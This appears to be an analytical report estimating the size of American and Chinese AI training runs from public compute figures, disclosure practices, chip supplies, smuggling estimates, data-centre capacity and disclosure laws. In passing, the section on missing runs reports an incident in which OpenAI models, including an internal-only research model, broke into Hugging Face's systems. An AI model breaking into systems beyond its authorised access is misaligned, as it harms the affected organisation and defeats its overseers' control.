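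This is weaker evidence of a Chinese slowdown than it looks, because the largest known American run also stopped growing for much of the same period. The largest developers in both countries may simply have become more secretive. For July 2026, the two fits to the ten largest runs imply that American runs are between 9 and 18 times as large as Chinese ones. Grok 4's training run was about 25 times as large as K3's by the middle estimate, and 12 to 50 times as large across the full range. The public record is therefore consistent with a gap that has kept growing since January 2025, and contains no evidence that the gap has closed.

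### Whether China has passed 10^26 FLOP

The public figures do not show that any Chinese run has exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had no Chinese run above that threshold. Of the later models, K3 comes closest, but it would have exceeded the threshold only if Moonshot ran 20,000 H200s for four months at the upper end of normal utilisation, or used a second cluster of faster chips.

Unconfirmed reports describe a ByteDance training run for a model with 10 trillion parameters. Even if that figure is right, it isn't enough to show whether the run passed 10^26 FLOP. If the share of active parameters were similar to that in K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model would have 300 to 375 billion active parameters and would pass 10^26 FLOP after about 45 to 55 trillion tokens. That is more than Alibaba used for Qwen3, but not implausibly more. A run of this kind is the most likely way for China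 to cross the threshold, but this one shouldn't count as a crossing until ByteDance confirms it or a well-documented estimate supports it.

The two thresholds also give a rough check on China's delay. GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, on Epoch AI's central estimate. The first Chinese entry above that size is Zhipu AI's GLM-4, ten months later in January 2024, but its parameter count is an unsourced guess. The first Chinese run to pass 10^25 on published figures was probably Pangu Ultra, 25 months after GPT-4. Grok 3 passed 10^26 in February 2025, and no Chinese run had been confirmed at that size by early December 2026, nearly 22 months later. A delay of around two years at both sizes is plausible, though the estimate is based on very few models.

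If the largest Chinese training run grew 3.1-fold a year from K3, it would reach 10^26 FLOP between spring 2027 and summer 2028. These dates are not very reliable, because records advance in jumps, as Grok 3 showed, and a developer with K3's resources would need only 2.5 to 10 times as much compute as K3 used. Moonshot is reportedly looking for more Blackwell chips for its next model.

### Why the newest model need not be the largest run

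Comparing the latest Chinese model with the latest American one misstates the gap in run size when a developer's newest model used less training compute than an older one. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 came out about half a year later and was the better model. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

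According to this argument, developers improved their models mainly by making pre-training larger until late 2024, when they found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks brought large gains for comparatively little compute. A developer in a hurry could take a smaller base model, apply much more of this training to it and release it sooner. Doing the same with a base as large as GPT-4.5 would have cost more and taken longer, because the developer would have needed more training tasks and experiments to use the extra compute well. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total compute, further progress requires a larger total again. It therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

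The Chinese releases show a similar pattern. Kimi K2 was among the strongest downloadable models of mid-2025, but it used less than a third as much compute as Pangu Ultra, which was three months older. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues that developers of open models have focused on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning while mostly staying at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot expects that if they keep applying better post-training to base models of the same size, their models will converge with one another and fall further behind the strongest closed ones, so it made K3's base model larger as well.

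Using release dates to measure the gap adds some error, because the delay between training and release can vary. When Epoch AI compared developers' spending with the cost of their final runs, it matched each period of spending to models released one quarter later, because companies pay for research and training several months before release. If one company releases a model a month after training and another tests its model for six months first, the second looks five months further behind than it is. An error of that size hardly matters for a gap of two years, but it would matter for a gap of six months.

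Comparing record runs can give quite a different ratio from comparing current products. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as the middle estimate for K3, but the ratio of GPT-5's compute to K3's could be much smaller if Epoch AI's argument about GPT-5 is right.

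## How undisclosed runs distort the national shares

China has 4 of the 33 models (12%) on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of training runs above 10^25 FLOP, but 3 of the 9 (33%) whose training compute estimates are labeled High-precision. Both counts go by the developer's headquarters, with Google DeepMind treated as American. The shares differ so much because the American companies with the most models on the list publish the least about them. The list is also missing some runs, which could come from either country.

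### Four kinds of missing run

The most common gap occurs when a developer releases a model but keeps its training details secret. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 to the public in December 2025, but Epoch AI's table comparing American and Chinese models lists no training compute for it. Such a model counts as notable, but a count with a compute threshold includes it only if Epoch's staff judge that it probably met the threshold.

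Companies never release some of the models they train. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) says that OpenAI's report on the incident gave the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". Outsiders learned of this model because of the break-in, but they still don't know its size, or whether it had its own pre-training run or was a variant of a released model.

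Developers also abandon runs, or finish a model and decide not to release it. Llama 4 Behemoth is on the list only because Meta described it before its training had finished. When a developer stops a run that is going badly and starts again, Epoch AI excludes the failed attempt from the model's training compute, even if the attempt is publicly known. An unreleased model can still be publicly known. Stanford HAI has an "unreleased" category for notable models that only their developers or selected partners can use.

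The remaining gap is state and military runs. The US government's Genesis Mission, set up by a 2025 order, is building an AI platform for science that draws on the national laboratories. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), directs officials to identify the platform's first data and models, but this doesn't show that the government has carried out a large run of its own. Epoch AI's database could not include a secret run by either country's armed forces, because Epoch requires reliable documentation that a model exists. State ownership alone doesn't keep a run out of the database, which includes Metabrain, from Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco.

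### What each developer publishes

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their most compute-intensive models. These three companies released 38 notable models in 2025, when the United States as a whole released 50. Stanford HAI still describes American models as more compute-intensive than Chinese ones, but warns that the comparison in recent years "cannot be fully substantiated" because American developers have not reported their training compute.

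The table shows what the main developers have published about some of their large runs.

| Developer | Country | Published training details |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | no parameters, tokens or training time for its leading models |
| Google DeepMind | United States | the same |
| Anthropic | United States | the same, apart from remarks about cost |
| xAI | United States | some information about chips and training time |
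| Meta | United States | parameters, tokens, chips and total FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Nvidia | United States | parameters and tokens for Nemotron-4 340B |
| DeepSeek | China | parameters, tokens and chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Huawei | China | parameters and tokens for Pangu Ultra |
| Alibaba | China | parameters and tokens for Qwen3, but no active parameters for Qwen3-Max |
| Moonshot | China | parameters and tokens for Kimi K2, but no tokens for Kimi K3 |
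| Zhipu AI | China | tokens but no parameters for GLM-4 |
| ByteDance | China | neither parameters nor tokens for Doubao-pro |

Chinese developers are generally more open, mainly because more of them release their models' weights, but the difference may be shrinking. Alibaba and Moonshot disclosed less about their larger, newer models than about earlier ones.

General measures of transparency are a poor guide to whether anyone can estimate a run's size. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, although the questions and the set of companies had changed. Training compute was among the least disclosed topics. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published a figure of 6×10^23 FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025.

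DeepSeek and Alibaba, which the index covered for the first time, scored in the middle group with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most of the 100 questions concern topics such as usage policies and environmental impact, so a company can publish the two numbers the compute formula needs and still score badly. xAI shared the lowest score, 14, yet Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok-2 and Grok-3 "High-precision". The scores also depend partly on who cooperated, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote theirs, while the researchers compiled those for Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

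### Counting only the well-documented runs

One response to secrecy is to count only runs with good estimates. The next table starts with the High-precision models on Epoch AI's list and adds the less certain ones step by step.

| Models included | China | United States | Elsewhere | All | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision only | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 33% |
| and Low-precision | 4 | 16 | 3 | 23 | 17% |
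| and Speculative, with a figure | 4 | 18 | 3 | 25 | 16% |
| and Speculative, without a figure | 4 | 26 | 3 | 33 | 12% |

The eight models without a figure all come from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and Sora) or Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made 19 of the 26 American models, and none of the 19 has a High-precision estimate.

The 33% is therefore a bad estimate of China's share, because it leaves out most of the American models. Their developers are secretive, but that isn't evidence that the runs were small. The 12% relies on guesses about individual models, but most are fairly safe. For example, it would be surprising if OpenAI had trained most of its flagship models with less than half the compute of GPT-4.

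The High-precision group is also less solid than its name suggests. Two of its three Chinese models, Doubao-pro and GLM-4, depend on parameter counts that the developers never confirmed. Without them, China has one model out of seven, or 14%, which is close to its share of the full list. Being equally strict with the American models would also remove the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth and the two Grok models, whose estimates draw partly on statements by Elon Musk. China would then have one out of four, or 25%. With so few models, changing the standard of evidence can easily produce any share between 10% and 35%.

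Missing figures matter more when adding up compute than when counting models. The 25 models with a compute figure total about 1.24×10^27 FLOP, and the four Chinese ones account for 8.4×10^25, or 7%. This total leaves out the eight American models without a figure, so the 7% is somewhat too high. Grok-3 accounts for 37% of the total. One unlisted Chinese run of 10^26 FLOP would double China's share of the compute to 14%, but would raise its share of the count only from 12% to 15%.

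### The models that might be above the threshold

Epoch AI could not rule out that 22 further known models are above the threshold. If all 22 are, China's share could be as low as 7% (4 of 55 models) if none of them is Chinese, or as high as 47% (26 of 55) if they all are, which would give China as many models as the United States.

The lower limit is slightly too low, because the 22 include the Chinese models Kling and Seedance. China's share is lowest if those two are below the threshold and the other 20 are above it, which gives 4 of 53, or 7.5%. The upper limit is much further from any plausible value. Epoch AI thinks each of the 22 models is probably below 10^25 FLOP, so it would be odd if more than half were above it. If exactly half were, China's share would be between 9% (4 of 44) and 34% (15 of 44), depending on how many of those 11 were Chinese.

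Some of the listed models could also drop off the list. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4×10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch's staff instead entered 1.0×10^25 FLOP, the amount used for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed that model. Removing Inflection-2.5 would lower the American count by one and leave China's share at about 12%.

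When a developer discloses little about a model, outside estimates may not show whether it passed the threshold. Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, is not among the 33. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax spent between $5 million and $51 million on computing for it, with a median of $18 million. At $2.25 an hour for H100 chips and 25% utilisation, the midpoints of the ranges Epoch AI assumes for pre-training, that spending would buy roughly 2×10^24 to 2×10^25 FLOP, which could put Hailuo 02 far below the threshold or comfortably above it.

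None of these limits covers runs that outsiders have never heard of.

### When missing runs cancel out

Missing runs don't change a country's share if the database misses the same fraction of every country's runs. The error depends only on how those fractions compare:

listed odds = true odds × (fraction of Chinese runs found ÷ fraction of other runs found)

The "odds" here are the number of Chinese runs divided by the number of other runs. Suppose China has carried out 20 large runs and other countries 60, so China's true share is 25%.

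| Chinese runs found | Other runs found | Listed, China | Listed, others | Apparent Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 50% | 90% | 10 | 54 | 16% |
| 90% | 50% | 18 | 30 | 38% |

The AI Index seems to contain a case where missing models in both countries cancel out. The full report gives 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models for 2025, while the web summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives 59 and 35. Stanford HAI doesn't explain the difference, but models added to the database after the first count would account for it. Both countries' totals are about a sixth higher in the summary, so China's share of their combined total is just over 37% in both versions.

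The omissions from the early counts above 10^23 FLOP did not cancel in this way. By September 2025, about 65 Chinese models and 139 others were known from the period covered by Epoch AI's April 2024 search. The search had found 19 of the Chinese models (29%) and 62 of the others (45%), so its ratio of Chinese to other models was about a third too low. The later numbers are surely incomplete too, and Epoch AI warns that developers are less likely to document models far below the frontier.

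Undisclosed runs leave China's share unchanged only if the same fraction of Chinese and other runs is missing. The list above 10^25 FLOP has about seven other models for each Chinese one, so about seven other runs would have to be missing for each missing Chinese run. If five American and five Chinese runs were missing, China's true share would be 9 out of 43, or 21%. The list would understate China's share even if American companies had left several times as many runs undisclosed as Chinese companies had.

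### Which country's runs are more likely to be missing

American training runs may be undercounted because the closed laboratories have large computing budgets and good uses for models they never sell. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a company can give an internal model fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems than a public product, and can use it to speed up its own AI research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* repeats an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments don't count as training runs, but a budget of this kind has room for large models that never become products.

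Secrecy about released models probably affects estimates of their size more than the count of them. Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from OpenAI, Google and four other American companies, so it is unlikely to have missed a flagship model from any of them. Sizes are harder to establish. Transformer reported that some people suggested xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but it called that figure dubious and cited other estimates closer to 10^26. This tenfold disagreement about the largest American run doesn't change the number of runs above 10^25 FLOP, but it changes the ratio between the largest American and Chinese runs tenfold.

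ByteDance seems the most likely Chinese developer to be undercounted. It has enough chips for runs of this size but only one model on the list. Stanford HAI counted three notable models from ByteDance in 2025, compared with 11 from Alibaba. ByteDance may simply have trained fewer large models, or it may have used its compute for recommendation systems and serving users. But it publishes little and sells mainly in China, so it could also have carried out several runs above 10^25 FLOP that no one abroad could estimate. The search for runs by other Chinese developers was less thorough.

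Even so, the count probably isn't missing many Chinese runs of this size. Epoch AI expected its weaker coverage of China to matter little near the frontier, and many Chinese developers want foreign users for their downloadable models. But the count could easily have missed two or three, and more than 20 runs would have to be missing from other countries to offset three Chinese ones. China's 12% share is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Comparisons of the size of the largest runs, however, are probably biased in China's favor, because the developers with the biggest budgets are American and have stopped publishing how large their runs are.

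### What disclosure laws add

No law has yet produced a public count of large training runs by country. The EU's planned list of models would come closest, but it would leave out many Chinese runs.

The 2023 American order directed the Commerce Department to collect companies' plans for training advanced models, the results of their safety tests and their plans to acquire large computing clusters, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*. A rule the department proposed in September 2024 would have made the reports quarterly. The rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, so even a complete set of reports would have covered only the American side of the comparison. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told officials to review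 everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached the 10^25 FLOP threshold, according to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as data quality or reach in the EU market. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, under Article 52(6), which DATUREX reproduces.

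The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions documents that developers must give authorities and summaries of training content that they must publish, but no list of models. On August 24 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), more than 30 companies received a request, but the Commission did not publish their names.

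Even a published list would probably still understate China's share of the runs. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers developers anywhere in the world, but only if they place a model on the EU market. A Chinese company that serves only Chinese users therefore has nothing to notify, while most leading American models are on sale in Europe.

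Lawyers disagree on whether the Act reaches models that stay inside a company. According to the commentary on Huxiu, it mostly doesn't, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Andrš warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope. Kwon and Casper set out how the Act could apply. Its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for one's own use, and under a recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. On that reading, the Act could cover a model that OpenAI's staff used every day in Europe, but might not cover one that they only tested. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers must notify it "when developing" a systemic-risk model, which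 suggests that notification can come before release.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the compute used for later retraining. It requires a public report when a developer makes such a model available to others. For models in internal use, large developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments every quarter, according to Kwon and Casper. Collecting the public reports could give a partial list of released models above 10^26 FLOP, though not their sizes. California also has no register of the developers that the law covers. Regulators need to know a model's training compute to tell whether the law applies, but they can demand that information only from companies already covered. New York's RAISE Act partly solves this problem by making large developers register every two years, which would allow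 a count of companies but not of their runs.

China has required companies to register generative AI services for the public since 2023, and the Cyberspace Administration of China publishes national lists of them. The lists omit training compute and models that companies use only internally, but they include services built on small models. The number of registrations therefore shows how many AI services Chinese companies offer to the public, and a single large training run can support dozens of them.

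## What chip supply implies about each country's runs

A large training run ties up thousands of chips for months. Chips leave traces that AI developers don't control, such as customs records and satellite images of cooling towers, so researchers can use them to check the counts even when developers publish nothing about their models. China has more than enough chips for a run above 10^26 FLOP, but few of its companies could put enough good chips in one place and spare them for a single model.

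### Chips needed for one run

Rearranging the hardware formula gives the number of chips:

chips ≈ training compute ÷ (time × peak speed × utilisation)

Analysts express mixed chips as H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. In 16-bit arithmetic an H100 peaks at 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, so at 35% utilisation for 90 days one chip performs:

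9.89×10^14 × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.7×10^21 FLOP

| Size of run | H100-equivalents for 90 days at 35% | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 37 | 20 to 65 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,700 | 2,000 to 6,500 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 37,000 | 20,000 to 65,000 |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (about the size of Grok 4) | 186,000 | 98,000 to 325,000 |

The low end of each range assumes 120 days at 50% utilisation, and the high end 60 days at 30%. Using 8-bit numbers would lower all the figures.

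China can match the United States in the number of runs above 10^23 FLOP with much less hardware, as the first row shows. If each of the 79 Chinese models that Akimitsu counted for 2025 had barely passed the threshold, about 2,900 H100-equivalents could have trained them all in the same 90 days, so the count at this threshold mostly reflects how many organisations want to train a model.

### The national stocks

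Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The estimate relies on customs records and on Taiwan's packaging of nearly all advanced AI chips, as 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) explains. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

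China's share by number of chips is 18%. The average chip in China therefore has only about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Nvidia's slow H20 accounts for some of the difference. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, but they equal only about 220,000 H100s in computing power. Since an H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed, that is roughly 1.5 million chips.

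Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is that smuggling added a further 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million.

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total, end of 2025 | Smuggled share | China's share of the world's stock | Runs of 10^26 FLOP the total could support at once |
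|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% | 7% | 40 |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% | 8% | 50 |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 13% | 75 |

Even in the first row, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 2.5% of the chips in China for three months, so a stock several times smaller would not have ruled one out. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likewise argues that US export controls can hold back a whole industry more easily than they can prevent any particular run.

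ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a higher total than Epoch AI's. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western cloud computing, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Much of the difference from Epoch AI's total probably comes from the rented chips. A colleague then estimated how much computing power China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The colleague admitted to a lot of guesswork and already knew Zakaria's answer, so the agreement is weak evidence.

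### How good is the smuggling estimate?

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One starts with chips that left legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, worth 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this figure because some allegations may be false or overstated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling had been detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. The median estimate was 530,000.

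The other method multiplies the number of sellers on China's black market by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, the staff assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They also added some chips that buyers smuggle in without a middleman. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total, and neither is settled. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. In the other case, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Where those chips went is unknown.

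The combined interval may also be too narrow. Epoch's staff averaged random draws from the two methods, which shrinks the range if the methods' errors are independent. But if journalists and prosecutors miss the same large smugglers, both estimates will be too low.

Two other estimates are similar in size to Epoch AI's, but the three are not independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, or about 10% of the training capacity China gained that year, with a range from 1% to 40%. ChinaTalk's total for 2024 and 2025 is 452,000 H100-equivalents, two thirds of Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its black-market model from CNAS.

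Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That would be a substantial part of the median estimate from a single route, although trading partners' records often differ for reasons other than smuggling.

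Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long maintained that there was no evidence of any diversion, arguing that the servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track. Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, contradicted him. Huang has since said he now believes that smuggling is happening, so the remaining disagreement is about the amount. PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he said this at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026.

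### Chips rented abroad

The smuggling estimates leave out chips outside China that serve Chinese customers over the internet. The databases credit a Chinese company's run to China wherever the chips are, so the counts can include runs on chips that these estimates omit. Ownership figures don't show who uses the chips either, because most leading developers don't own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out.

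In the best public estimate of rented computing power, Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reaches that range by starting with the 16 million or so that belong to the main American cloud companies and allowing for what American AI labs rent. The upper figure is nearly five times the median estimate for all the chips inside China. It would mean that Chinese customers had rented more than half of the American companies' capacity, so it is best read as a sign of how little cloud companies disclose.

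The lower figure is more informative. It about equals the median smuggling estimate. Adding it to the 1.9 million H100-equivalents inside China gives about 2.5 million, close to ChinaTalk's total. National shares based on chip location therefore probably understate what Chinese developers can use, perhaps by a quarter or more. Renting also partly avoids the quality problem, because foreign data centres can legally buy Nvidia's newest chips.

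*Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, because the Chinese government had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. At one H100-equivalent each, the stored chips would add about a third to China's total at the end of 2025. Several big Chinese internet companies had each received roughly 10,000 H200s. At 35% utilisation, that many chips could complete a run of 2.7×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 11 months.

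Larger shipments could have a much greater effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers the export of three million H200s to China in 2026. These chips would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and more than one and a half times what the country had at the end of 2025.

### Horinger and other large sites

Chips spread over hundreds of data centres are of little use for one large run, because chips working on the same run have to exchange data constantly. Developers can link several sites, but this is harder than using one. The size of a country's largest data centres is therefore a better guide to its largest possible runs than its total stock of chips.

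Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that the campus has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

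Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how the campus has grown. Epoch's staff judged a building to be in use when its structure was complete and satellite images showed the cooling fans turning.

| Date | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 176 days |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 82 days |
| August 2026 | 81,000 | 41 days |
| December 2026 (estimate) | 104,000 | 32 days |
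| February 2028 (projection) | 141,000 | 24 days |

If one developer had the whole Horinger campus, it could now complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. Until May 2026 the same run would have taken nearly six months, longer than the usual two to four months. A run the size of Grok 4, which xAI trained in 2025, would take almost seven months on the present campus and four months on the campus at its projected 2028 size. If Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents are 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million and could complete the Grok 4 run in two weeks.

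The 81,000 figure is uncertain. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so the staff inferred the types (Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C) from public sources and from which chips were available at the time. They also assumed that about 76% of the racks were full, the reported average for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, the figure would be about 107,000, or 9% of Colossus 2. But the campus probably serves many customers, so perhaps no single developer has ever had most of its chips.

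Horinger might not be China's largest site. In August 2026 the Chinese company Envision finished building what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility in nearby Ulaanqab, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026). A building's size doesn't show how many chips are in it, so this claim can't be compared with Epoch AI's figures. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters up to July 2025 and treated the Chinese totals as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

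People familiar with DeepSeek's plans say it will install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for its own use, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that each of these chips equals about half an H100, so the cluster would have about 78,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Horinger has now. At 35% utilisation, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. If DeepSeek builds the cluster, it will have enough domestic chips for such a run without renting any.

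### Chip quality

An H100-equivalent measures rated speed, not how much of that speed a training run uses. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions that this may not hold for actual performance.

Software is a large part of the problem. Chinese chips' software is less stable and less well documented than Nvidia's, so Chinese developers will probably still prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. They can train on domestic chips, but it costs more. If poor software lowered utilisation from 35% to 20%, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need 65,000 H100-equivalents, or about 130,000 Ascend 950DTs. DeepSeek's planned cluster would still be large enough for that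 run.

Some evidence suggests that large runs on domestic chips are already possible. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is technically plausible. If each accelerator was about half as fast as an H100, the cluster could perform at most roughly 7×10^25 FLOP in a 90-day run at 35% utilisation.

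China's chip production is unlikely to close its gap with the United States soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Modern AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of about 100 to 1. Meanwhile, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

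### Compute per company

A developer can use only the chips it owns or rents, so the distribution of chips among companies matters as well as the national total. By the median estimate, the smuggled chips together have about as much computing power as the American company xAI alone had at the end of 2025.

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, puts the ratio of computing power between the top five American labs and the top five Chinese labs at about 10 to 1. ByteDance adds to the Chinese total by renting chips overseas. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a similar national ratio of 9 to 1, but gives one leading American lab only about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart.

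Five American labs together could have almost 10 times as much computing power as five Chinese labs, even if the largest American lab had only 3.5 times as much as the largest Chinese one. Suppose each American lab has 35 units, one Chinese lab has 10 and the other four have 2 each, for totals of 175 and 18. The leading Chinese lab could then carry out runs about 30% as large as the American ones, while the other four would be far behind. The real distribution is unknown, but if it is similar, chip supply limits the number of very large Chinese runs more than the size of the largest one.

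China could also pool its chips, an objection Parrack considers. A tenth of its stock at the end of 2025 would have been enough to complete a run the size of Grok 4 in 90 days. The stock estimates don't rule this out, but companies or the government would have to take chips away from other work, and most of those chips are spread across different places and are of different types.

Investment is similarly lopsided. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. That is about nine times as much per company per year. Brookings argues that Chinese policymakers and most of the country's AI industry care more about building efficient models and getting people to use AI than about having the most computing power. If so, a shortage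 of very large Chinese runs is partly a choice, and more chips would not necessarily lead to many more of them.

### Why chips do not convert directly into runs

Much of the chip stock serves users, and even the part used for research mostly doesn't train released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' research budgets with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The figures for OpenAI, the third company, are Epoch AI's own estimates for 2024.

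| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Research chips needed for one 10^26 FLOP run a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 95,000 |
| Zhipu AI | $216 million | 12.3% | 74,000 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 41,000 |

The last column applies each company's share to the earlier calculation. A run that occupies 37,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days uses as much computing as about 9,200 running for a full year. If that is 9.6% of a developer's research computing, the developer needs about 95,000 H100-equivalents for research all year, plus those that serve its users.

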